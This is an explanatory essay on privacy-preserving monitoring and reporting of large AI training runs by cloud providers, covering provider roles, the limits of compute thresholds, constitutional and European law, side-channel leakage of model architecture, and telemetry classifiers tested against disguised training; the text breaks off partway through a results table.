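# Privacy-preserving monitoring and reporting of large AI training runs by cloud providers

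## How large training runs are bought, and who can see them

Cloud providers rent out computers in their data centers. Some offer the specialized chips that artificial intelligence (AI) developers use to train their largest models. Because a provider assigns, bills for and maintains the machines, it knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and often how hard the chips are working, without reading the customer's code, data or model. Some AI policy researchers want governments to use this knowledge by having providers watch for very large training runs and report them to an authority, while keeping the content of the work private. Without such an arrangement, a government learns of a run mainly from the company that carries it out.

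### Chips, training and the FLOP

An AI chip, or accelerator, does many simple calculations at once. The best-known kind is Nvidia's graphics processing unit (GPU); Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Scientists and graphics studios also use such chips, so a large order does not prove that the buyer is working on AI. A node is a single computer with its own memory and storage, often with several accelerators inside. Nodes connected by a fast network form a cluster, which can work on one job, and a data center is the building that houses clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. A job is called a workload, whether it is training a model, answering users' queries or running a physics simulation.

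A model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that are set during training. The chips run a batch of data through the model, measure how far the output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch. Inference is the use of the finished model. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) describes training as an expensive job that a developer does once, while serving a model to the public takes computing power around the clock, and more of it with every new user. In practice, development has more than these two stages. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper on cloud providers and AI regulation, divides a model's life into four: design experiments, the main training run, further refinement, and deployment.

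The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that it takes, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A FLOP count is a total and should not be confused with a chip's speed, which is so many FLOP per second. The two are connected:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak and a training run achieves 40 percent of this (round figures, for illustration). A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take one chip about 7,900 years. Ten thousand chips would need more than nine months, and 100,000 chips about four weeks. 10^26 FLOP is also an example of a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies. The threshold differs from law to law.

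The chips must also be linked. They have to combine their results before the next batch can begin, and one slow connection holds up the rest, so developers put them close together on the fastest network they can get. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs needed chips in the same physical place, and they expected a leading run that year to use tens of thousands of accelerators. According to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas. A developer can hardly assemble that much hardware unnoticed, but who notices depends on how it got the chips.

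### Renting, partnering and owning

Anthropic mostly rents its compute, mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2026 it added a series of deals with Elon Musk's SpaceX, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, an article on Anthropic's October prospectus. One of these deals gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* lists Anthropic's earlier arrangements: up to 5 gigawatts of capacity with Amazon, 5 gigawatts with Google and Broadcom, $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud, and a $50 billion investment with Fluidstack.

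Each of these providers can observe the part of Anthropic's work that it hosts. Anthropic has written software that assigns workloads to chips across the providers, and only Anthropic is in a position to see all of the work. If a training run stays with one provider, that provider can follow it from start to finish. But a customer with this many suppliers could spread its work so that none of them sees anything unusual.

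A very large rental may not be for training, either. Anthropic said it wanted Colossus 1 mainly to relieve a shortage of capacity for paying Claude users, which is inference. Across the whole company, however, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion of an $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic runs all its computing capacity as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. A provider can therefore use an invoice to work out how large a training run could have been, but needs other evidence to establish that one took place.

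Customers care about even this much exposure. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers, which are also its competitors, may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs and use this in their own strategies. The warning suggests that bare facts about usage have commercial value. It isn't evidence that any supplier has used them this way, because companies list possible risks in a prospectus whether or not they have occurred.

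OpenAI's arrangement with Oracle is closer to a partnership, in which a provider builds and runs capacity for one developer. At Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate building program, Crusoe develops the campus and Oracle operates it as part of its cloud business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there. A similar site is under construction in New Mexico, with chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in a public directory of AI data centers.

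In a partnership of this kind, the provider knows whose machines these are and what they are for, so it does not have to pick a training run out of thousands of small customers' jobs. It still has to tell training from other work. *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) notes that the two finished buildings at Abilene were running both training and inference in March 2026. The same article mentions reports that Oracle had taken on more than $100 billion of debt to meet its Stargate commitments. A provider that has staked so much on one customer is well placed to watch it, but voluntary reports are unlikely because the provider has little commercial reason to say anything that would trouble that customer.

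When a developer owns its data center, no outside cloud provider can observe its training runs. For example, SpaceX was training its model Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). As Anthropic's cloud provider, SpaceX has a view of a rival's usage, but no outside provider observes SpaceX's own training run. An authority that wants to know about Grok 5 must ask SpaceX or take measurements from outside the data center.

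Heim and colleagues included internal use in their proposal to close this legal gap, so that a technology company could not escape a duty by declaring that it has no customer. A practical difficulty remains, because the company would then be reporting on itself.

New contracts also make it harder to distinguish renting from owning. Around the end of September 2026, Anthropic began signing commitments for what it calls Anthropic Direct. Partner companies find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers. Anthropic leases the computing capacity from them, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Forlini describes this as Anthropic essentially setting up its own data centers. How much a partner can see will depend on who controls the software that manages the machines, and a lease can give that control to either side. A firm that supplies only the building and electricity might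 see the power draw and little else, and lawmakers regulating "cloud providers" would have to specify whether the term includes such a firm.

### Four roles for a provider, and the comparison with banks

*Governing Through the Cloud* sets out what a provider could do for a regulator from this position. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and his seven co-authors published it in March 2024. They distinguish four roles:

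- As a securer, the provider protects the customer's work, for example by keeping thieves away from the weights of a finished model.
- As a record keeper, it stores basic facts about usage, so that after an accident investigators can find out who trained the system responsible.
- As a verifier, it checks what customers say. A customer might declare that it used its chips for several small models and not for one large model above a threshold; the provider compares this with the actual pattern of use.
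- As an enforcer, it withholds or withdraws computing power, for instance until the customer proves that it has notified the government of a planned run.

They treat reporting to government as a separate act. In many cases, they would have the provider keep its records to itself and hand them over only when existing law requires it, as with a warrant. For large training runs, they think regulators may want to require providers to report without waiting for a request.

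The paper also rates how feasible each role is. It rates record keeping as highly feasible, since providers already log hardware type and hours of use for billing, and detecting large-scale training as "likely feasible". It considers checking the particular code or data in a workload impossible without looking at the content, though its authors hope that special hardware might change this. These judgments rest on privacy policies, published research and six interviews with commercial providers, and the paper describes its proposal as a conceptual model that is not ready to be put into practice. It was also written with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, in mind. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the paper's legal examples are out of date, but its division into roles does not depend on them.

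This approach is modeled on bank regulation. Rules against money laundering require banks to identify their customers, keep records and act against illicit payments, so a regulator can reach many account holders through a smaller number of institutions. Heim and colleagues point out that far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than can open a bank account, which should make the task easier. They also adopt the banks' central duty, known as know-your-customer (KYC), which requires a firm to establish who its customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it, so that a shell company cannot hide the real user. Janet Egan and Heim had proposed such a scheme for large-scale computing in 2023. Heim and colleagues expect cloud providers to face the same problems as banks. For example, people split one large payment into several small ones to avoid automatic reports, a practice known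 as structuring, and a developer could split a workload in the same way.

The comparison with banks is only partly useful. A bank sees the amount of a payment, the sender and the recipient, which is much of what an investigator wants to know, while a cloud provider sees chips, hours and electricity and has to infer the purpose. Banks also do not usually compete with the customers they report on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's, and they also hold large investments in the company and buy its models.

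### Who tells what to whom

Keeping records, checking claims, reporting and publishing are different acts, and much confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one. A provider that keeps records need not show them to anyone. It can check a customer's claim against those records and may not have to disclose anything further. When it reports, it gives information to an authority, which can keep it confidential. Publication makes the information available to everyone, including competitors and foreign governments. A person may reasonably support a duty to keep records and oppose publication, because an argument against one is not automatically an argument against the other.

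The public now learns a good deal about large computing deals from disclosures to investors. SpaceX's prospectus named Anthropic as a customer and gave the price, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with either side able to end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Details from confidential filings can also leak. On 29 September 2026, Reuters reported from an earlier confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the public version, released on 26 October, had an aggregate figure for committed spending blacked out. Anyone who designs a confidential channel for reports on training runs should expect some leaks of this kind.

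The value of a report also depends on who makes it. A developer's report about itself can be complete, because the developer knows the purpose of the run, the total computation and every site involved. But Heim and colleagues warn that self-reports may become unreliable as companies have more to gain from obscuring the facts. A provider's report about its customer covers less, and only the provider's own machines, but it comes from a second party with its own records. Both kinds of statement exist for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave the number of GPUs and the location. In November 2026 Oracle, while reassuring investors about its finances, named its Abilene campus as the place where the model was trained, as CNA reported in *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Oracle's statement supports OpenAI's account of the location but does not confirm the size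 of the run. To confirm that, a regulator would need the length of the run and the speed that the chips actually achieved.

Requiring cloud providers to supply such figures raises three questions. How much can a provider or an outside inspector determine about a training run without reading its content? If the methods work well enough, should the law require providers to report what they find? And if governments and companies could see one another's large runs, would they feel less need to race for computing power, or would each new report give them a reason to buy more?

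## What "privacy-preserving" means when a cloud provider monitors its customers

Whether a provider can monitor a training run "without reading its content" depends on what counts as content and who must not see it. For example, a method may keep a customer's code secret but still reveal the date of the customer's next model.

### Three layers of information

What a provider can know about a customer falls into three layers: the account, the hardware and the content.

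The account layer covers who the customer is, what it rents and what it pays. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and found that they collect legal names, identity documents, bank and tax details, IP addresses and device language settings. Providers may bill for hardware by the second. They also use account records for marketing and to catch fraud, and share some of them with other firms for the same purposes.

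The hardware layer covers how the machines behave. Providers monitor power consumption and the traffic between nodes to find faults. Some also record readings from inside a node, called telemetry, such as how busy the chips are and how fast they move data to and from memory. Google and Alibaba have released some of this data for research. A provider sees less of what happens inside a "bare metal" machine, on which the customer runs all the software, but it still controls the network.

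The content layer consists of the customer's code, data, model weights and hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training). Providers have largely cut off their own access to this layer. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and shield it even while a program is using it. Amazon and Microsoft also let customers keep the encryption keys to themselves. Amazon's terms allow it to disclose a customer's content only with consent or when legally compelled.

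A provider can use data from the account and hardware layers to estimate what type of work is running and how much computation it has used. Without seeing the content of the work, it cannot check other claims, such as whether a developer trained a model on biological sequence data, or whether the developer ran a required safety test and reported the true result. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to give providers access to code and data to settle such questions.

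Proposals differ on what information monitoring may collect. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) say that software built into chips should collect only a limited set of critical information and exclude training data. But one of their examples of acceptable information is a snapshot of the model's weights. The weights are the developer's finished product, and probably among the last things it would want to share.

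### Private from whom

A report on a large training run mostly exposes commercial information rather than personal information. The run's size and timing reveal almost nothing about any individual, but a developer may guard them closely as trade secrets to protect its advantage over competitors. Personal privacy covers information about people, such as an engineer's email address in an access log or a patient's records in a training set.

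The harm from a disclosure also depends on who receives it. The provider already has the account records and much of the telemetry, but a government that receives them may want to use them for other purposes, such as export control or intelligence. Foreign customers have more reason to worry about this. Heim and colleagues mention a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services on request, and 2022 US orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that required Microsoft to give access to at least 42,000 accounts. Competitors would need a leak or a published report to get the information.

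A scheme can therefore keep a customer's information private from one party but not from another. If a provider sends a regulator exact figures through a secure channel, the figures stay hidden from the customer's competitors but not from the state.

### What physical signals give away

Researchers who design methods for detecting training runs often call them privacy-preserving because they don't read the customer's content. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips can give once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. It describes this telemetry as "content-agnostic and privacy-preserving", since the monitor has no access to weights, training data or hyperparameters. Somebody may still be able to infer private information from the readings, however, and the paper cites experiments in which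 physical signals revealed the design of a neural network.

One of these, *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), used a $3 magnetic sensor placed a few millimeters from a GPU's power cable. A neural network runs as a series of steps, and each kind of step draws current in its own way. The chip idles briefly between steps and the current drops sharply, so the signal shows where each step begins and ends. A program labeled each sample of the signal with the step that produced it, with 96.8 percent accuracy. Other programs estimated the dimensions of each layer, and a final calculation adjusted the estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input. The recovered sequence of steps matched the original exactly for 40 of the 64 test networks.

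Maia and colleagues then rebuilt seven well-known networks from their signals. They had to train the copies from scratch because the signal depends on the kind of operation, not on the numbers that go into it. After training, the copies classified images about as well as the originals. The attack exposed the architecture, meaning the arrangement and size of the layers, but neither the weights nor the data. Heim and colleagues list architecture among the facts that a provider can verify only with access to content, though a provider may be able to make a good guess without it.

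Encryption does not necessarily protect a customer's privacy. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) describes an attack on small devices in which the attacker records traffic on the connections to the memory and the processor. The attacker needs only the addresses the data goes to, so the attack works even when the data is encrypted. It requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud provider always has.

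Adding up the readings over a whole job does not reliably protect customers' privacy either. *InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) used totals that did not show the order of events and picked the right architecture out of 90 candidates every time. Accuracy fell to 75 percent on a different type of GPU. The method relied on a profiler, a diagnostic tool that lists the names of the small programs running on a chip. Ordinary telemetry does not include those names. The method also chooses from a list of known designs, so it cannot describe a new one.

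These experiments differ from monitoring a large training run. Maia and colleagues took 47,000 readings a second from a single chip while it ran an already trained network on inputs of known size. They got their best results when they had trained their method on the same type of chip, and they believe slower sampling would miss the shortest steps. None of the three works recovered the design of a large language model from once-a-second readings of the thousands of chips training it.

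Still, faster and more detailed readings increase both the privacy risk and the detector's power. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a monitor with more telemetry, or with additional physical sensors, would improve on their results. It would also collect more of the data that Maia and colleagues exploited. A provider that promises not to read content should therefore also say how often it samples, which readings it takes and how long it keeps them.

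### A specimen report

An attacker who wants to know a developer's plans may not need any of this, because an ordinary report could contain them. Heim and colleagues give about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 days at 34 percent of their peak speed, as the hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so these figures actually come to about 1.6 × 10^26. A provider's report on such a run, with an invented customer and dates, might look like this:

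| Field | Entry | What a regulator learns | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Company A, controlled by Company B | Whom to contact, and whether a sanctioned owner is behind the account | Who is training, and with whose backing |
| Chips | 60,000 H100s in one cluster | Whether the customer had enough hardware to cross the threshold | How much capacity the company has secured, and from whom |
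| Hours | 1 March to 29 May, day and night | How long the run lasted, and when to ask for test results | The approximate cost, and when a new model could be ready |
| Workload type | Training, high confidence | Whether a duty on training runs may apply | That the chips are building a new model and not serving users |
| Estimated computation | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Whether the run crossed the threshold | The likely size of the model |

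The fields reveal more together than separately. Multiplying chips by hours gives 129.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $260 million at an illustrative price of $2 each. Dividing the estimated FLOP by what the chips could have done at full speed gives 34 percent, a measure of how well the company's engineers use their hardware. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter (a number in the weights) per token (a fragment of text). A competitor who guesses that Company A used 20 trillion tokens can therefore estimate that the model has about 1.3 trillion parameters, which may be wrong but is a much better starting point than a rumor.

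A regulator that only wants to know whether a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP does not need the number of chips or the hours they ran, but without them it has to trust the provider's arithmetic. Timing also greatly affects how much a report reveals. A report filed in March reveals a model that the public may not see until the summer, while the same report filed after the launch reveals much less. But a regulator that wants to act before the run is over needs the early report.

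### When the provider is also a competitor

A provider that competes with its customer also belongs in the right-hand column of this table. It already knows the customer, the chips and the dates, and a duty to monitor adds a reason to analyze them. A provider that must report training needs staff to work out whether a customer is training a model, which it would not need to know if it only logged power draw to find broken machines. The information in the last two fields of the report may not exist until the staff do this analysis.

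The provider could restrict the analysis to a separate team, log every access and forbid any other use. Heim and colleagues want terms of service to state clearly how providers collect, store and use such data. In the longer term, they see a need for rules that keep providers and customers sufficiently independent, which they compare to the limits many industries place on platform owners who trade on their own platforms. But an outsider can hardly tell whether two departments of one company have shared information. An independent body could do the analysis instead, so that the provider never produces the estimates, but another organization would then hold the detailed readings and could leak them.

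Heim and colleagues warn that when a provider and its customer are close partners, they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic's success but could also benefit from studying its runs, so a regulator would have to worry both that Amazon looks too closely at those runs and that it reports too little about them. Limits on data sharing within Amazon address only the first worry, and the second calls for outside auditors, who would see the data too.

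### Safeguards and what they cost

Data minimization means collecting only what a stated purpose requires. For a rule about very large training runs, a provider could leave out nearly all its customers, since few ever rent enough hardware for such a run. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The government would then learn little about lawful runs, but it also could not tell whether a provider that reported nothing had found nothing suspicious or had not looked. Lu accepts that the scheme will be less useful to regulators if they receive less information.

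Reports can also give bands instead of exact figures. A report of "between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP" shows that Company A crossed a threshold of 10^26 and hides how efficiently the company uses its chips. Bands work badly when a customer uses several providers. Suppose three providers each report between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The total could be anywhere from 9 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, so the regulator cannot tell whether a run split among them crossed the threshold.

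Deleting records sooner reduces the damage from a leak, but investigators will need them if an accident happens years after training. A provider could delete the second-by-second readings early and keep daily totals. That would preserve the size and dates of the run, but nobody could later re-examine the readings for signs that the run was disguised.

Under staged disclosure, the provider keeps the details and releases them only as needed. Heim and colleagues, for example, would give regulators only high-level usage data on request. A false alarm, however, puts an innocent customer under pressure to reveal what its job really was. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that the customer could instead produce a minimal example of a different, permitted workload that sets off the same alarm. This would prove that the detector makes this kind of mistake,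 but not that it made one in this case, since a guilty customer could produce such an example too.

For general policy, a government may not need reports on individual customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that it could follow trends in AI development using aggregated, anonymous statistics. But very few companies do very large runs, so these statistics can still reveal information about each one. If a regulator publishes the combined computation of two companies, each can subtract its own share and learn the other's. Removing the names does not help much either, because people in the industry know which companies could afford 60,000 chips.

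Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, offers a mathematical guarantee against such subtraction. The publisher adds random noise to a statistic, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one customer were missing from the data. Take two data sets D and D′ that differ by one customer. A randomized procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

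Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. In the standard method for sums and counts, the average size of the noise equals the most that one customer can contribute, divided by ε. Suppose ε is 1. If the regulator publishes the number of customers with a large run, the published number will be off by about 1 on average, because one customer changes the count by at most 1. If it publishes total FLOP, and a single customer may account for up to 10^27, the average error is also 10^27, which could be more than the true total. Differential privacy therefore suits counts and statistics that cover many customers of similar size. It cannot be applied to a report on a named customer, because the purpose of such a report is to single that customer out.

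### Lu's constitutional argument

In the United States, the Constitution also limits what a government may demand. Lu, who wrote her article as a student at Stanford Law School, examines the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the First, which protects the right to speak and to stay silent. She would allow reports of objective usage figures but reject compelled access to encrypted content.

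The Fourth Amendment binds the government and anyone who acts as its agent, so it does not restrict a provider that inspects customers' work for its own business reasons. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse, in particular *United States v. Miller* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned users' files. The law required Google to report any such images it found but not to search for them. Lu believes a rule the Department of Commerce drafted in 2024 would survive a Fourth Amendment challenge for the same reason, because it covered only training runs that providers already knew about. That reasoning offers limited support for a law that orders providers to look for large runs.

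Such a law would have to rely on another of her arguments, that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in usage figures. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect the phone numbers a person dials, since the telephone company records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat purchases of computing power and usage logs the same way. She thinks encrypted content is different because encryption resembles a locked container.

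The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption does not create a reasonable expectation of privacy, because it only translates a text into something hard to read. Lu sides with critics who answer that a secret key keeps people out in a way that a foreign language does not. She adds that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital data, for example in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned mobile phone location records. Courts have also disagreed on whether customers give up their protection by accepting a provider's terms of service.

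*Carpenter* is a problem for Lu's own distinction, however. The phone company's location records in that case contained no conversations, yet the Court protected them because they revealed so much. A customer might claim similar protection for detailed telemetry if someone could reconstruct a model's design from it. A court could reply that *Carpenter* was about a person's movements, while a training run is a company's commercial activity. The customer's claim would be much weaker for total chip-hours than for second-by-second readings.

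Under the First Amendment, the government may compel commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a statement of when a run took place and how much computing power it used would qualify. A judgment on whether the model could help with malicious hacking might not, since the provider would have to give an opinion on something it cannot see. The entry "training, high confidence" in the specimen report lies somewhere between the two, because it is an inference based on measurements.

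Lu objects most to laws that would force providers to write software to decrypt their customers' data. Courts have recognized some computer code as speech. She argues that large providers' encryption code expresses their public commitment to privacy, so a compulsory backdoor would make them contradict themselves. She expects a general mandate to fail strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, because it would expose all users' data to find a few dangerous projects. Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt, among others, have argued that purely functional code is not protected speech. Lu replies that the providers' code is expressive as well as functional.

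No court has settled the point. It came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help it open a suspect's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before a court heard the dispute, as Bernabei and colleagues recount. Lu's speech argument is weaker than her argument about searches because the encryption decisions she cites arose from academic work, and the court later withdrew the best-known one. The speech argument has little bearing on reports that stay within the account and hardware layers, but it would become important if a law required providers to find out what data a model had learned from.

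### People and companies in European law

European data protection law distinguishes between people and companies more than between metadata and content. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 covers information about identified or identifiable individuals, but not data about companies as such. If a corporation rents 60,000 chips, the GDPR does not cover the number of chips, the hours or the FLOP, but it does cover the names, email addresses and IP addresses of the employees who run the account. If a researcher rents chips in her own name, her usage record is personal data too.

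A company must rely on its contract and on trade-secret law to protect its business secrets. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, protects secret information if it has commercial value because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. But the directive allows laws that require companies to disclose such information to public authorities in the public interest.

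An American reporting duty could still conflict with the GDPR. The Commerce Department's draft asked for foreign customers' names, addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses, which will often identify individuals. Heim and colleagues stress that a provider needs a solid legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data, and note that the EU's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for sending such data to the United States. They suggest that American providers could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, provided that government shares some of the information with the United States. The US government would then depend on its ally for what it learns and how soon it learns it.

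A provider could avoid part of the conflict by reporting the company's name and a general contact address, without naming individual employees. That would remove the information that European data protection law protects most strictly. The report would still include the chips, dates and FLOP, which are more useful to competitors than an engineer's email address. The customer would depend on trade-secret law and on the regulator receiving the report to keep those details confidential.

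## Telling training from other work by the chips' own readings

A provider that reports "training, high confidence", as in the specimen above, needs a way to reach that conclusion without reading the customer's code. In workload classification, a program infers the type of work by comparing readings from the customer's chips with readings from jobs whose type is known.

### From readings to an alarm

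The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built in 2026 shows how this works in practice. They proceeded in five steps:

1. *Choose the signals.* Their nine once-a-second readings come from the Nvidia Management Library, a standard tool that supplies them at no cost in speed. Besides power draw, temperature and memory use, they cover how busy the processor and the memory are, the speeds of two internal clocks, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer.
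2. *Cut the readings into time windows.* Their main results use windows of 30 seconds, with a new window starting every 15 seconds.
3. *Compute features.* A feature is a number that summarizes something about a window. They computed 166 of them. Each of the nine signals has 13 basic statistics, such as its average, maximum and spread, which makes 117. Others capture rhythm. For example, the program correlates a window's power readings with the same readings shifted by 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds. If power dips every ten seconds, the correlation at a shift of ten is high.
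4. *Fit a classifier to labeled examples.* They chose a random forest, a collection of decision trees (400 in this case). Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, grown from a random part of the data, and the forest combines the trees' answers.
5. *Set an alarm level.* The forest produces a probability that the window shows training, and the provider decides how high it must be to raise a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to set the level low and accept more false alarms. A cloud provider would probably set it higher to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

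The version meant for practical use has two forests. The first uses every feature to decide whether the work is AI. The second separates training from inference without using absolute levels such as average watts, so it has to rely on the shape and rhythm of the signals and cannot simply memorize how much power a particular chip or model uses.

### Why training leaves a trace

Inference consists of forward passes, in which the model turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter per token and the backward pass about four, which gives the rule of thumb of six FLOP for training. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer can change when the resulting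 energy use occurs but cannot avoid it without giving up the training.

This argument has a gap, because the ratio applies per token and the monitor has no count of the tokens processed. A chip that answers queries at full capacity may be as busy as one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari's own tests show that a single measure of intensity is not enough to identify training. They ran 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of H100 and counted how many operations the chip did for each byte it moved from memory. In 101 of them (35 percent), the result fell within the range for training. They chose the configurations to be difficult, so the share in ordinary use could be lower, but a provider still has to look at how the readings change over time.

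Training repeats the same step many thousands of times in a regular rhythm. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide the step into the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update, which changes the weights. They found the update especially easy to recognize. They expect memory speed rather than arithmetic to limit the update, which would explain why the chip's power draw drops briefly each time. They used an external probe that sampled millions of times a second. Readings taken once a second will miss much of that detail.

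In a large run, the chips regularly exchange results, which adds its own pattern to the readings. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier learned to recognize these exchanges in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. But the nine readings do not include traffic on the fast direct links between GPUs, so the classifier presumably detected the exchanges through side effects, such as changes in power and utilization.

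### From a university cluster to a proposal for regulation

Researchers first developed these methods to run computing centers more efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues released labeled data from 3,430 jobs on a university cluster in which each GPU node had two Nvidia V100 chips. The task was to identify which of 26 neural network designs a job was running, using about a minute of data from each GPU on seven readings, including power, temperature and memory use. A random forest was right 93 percent of the time on data from the middle of the jobs and 82 percent on data from the first minute. Tang and colleagues suspect that the opening phase, when a program loads and prepares its data, looks much the same whatever the model, so a provider should not rely on the first minute of data to classify a job.

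The experiment shows that ordinary telemetry can be enough to tell known designs apart, without the profiler that the InferNet attack relied on. All the labeled jobs were training jobs, so it does not show that a provider can tell training from inference.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed using workload classification in regulation. A provider would first narrow its monitoring by size, watching only the few hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It would collect labeled data from jobs on those configurations, perhaps together with other providers, and use the data to set simple thresholds or fit a classifier. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to stand out by its size, fairly constant utilization, regular communication between chips and little traffic to the internet.

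The provider, acting as verifier, compares the classifier's result with the customer's own declaration of what the job is. If the two disagree or the classifier's result is uncertain, the provider investigates further. It can then ask the customer a specific question, such as why a job declared as inference looks like training.

Heim and colleagues had doubts about the evidence available at the time because researchers had mostly produced the labeled data by running the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and fewer kinds of hardware than a real provider has. They also warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

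### What Rahman and Tajdari tested

Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia addressed some of these doubts. Rahman and Tajdari published their work in June 2026 and presented it at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 for data centers. The runs fell into four groups:

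- 446 ordinary training runs, on models of up to 70 billion parameters
- 421 training runs disguised as something else
- 352 inference runs, mostly of language models
- 185 other runs, including scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, graphics and idle chips

The classifier was right on 98.2 percent of 30-second windows from runs it had not seen. It caught 98.9 percent of the windows that showed training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well. Logistic regression, a simpler method that weighs each feature separately, reached 90 percent accuracy. A random forest did much better, so combinations of features seem to distinguish training from other work.

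Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on types of GPU it had not encountered, fitting it on eight types and testing it on the ninth, for each of the nine in turn. It scored 100 percent on eight of them and over 99 percent on the B200. A classifier fitted on only one type did less well on others, and sometimes did worse than chance when fitted on a consumer chip and tested on a data center chip.

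The near-perfect scores on new hardware are better evidence about unfamiliar chips than about unfamiliar work, because the classifier may have seen the same jobs on other hardware. In another test, which held back one undisguised workload at a time, average accuracy was 97.6 percent. That test is closer to a provider's situation, because customers will regularly run jobs that weren't used to fit its classifier.

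### Five rounds against disguised training

A developer that wants to avoid a report may try to make training look like other work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore tested the classifier against such disguises over five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises aimed at the classifier's weaknesses, measured how many got through, and refitted the classifier with the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise, and the classifier caught each one after being refitted with examples of it.

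In the harder test, the researchers simulated a disguise that nobody has cataloged by training the classifier on all but one family of disguises and testing it on the family they had left out.

| Round | General kind of disguise | Caught by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Caught after refitting, with this disguise left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered utilization | 6–96% | 59–100% |
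| 2 | Reduced memory use, or imitation of other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training presented as inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
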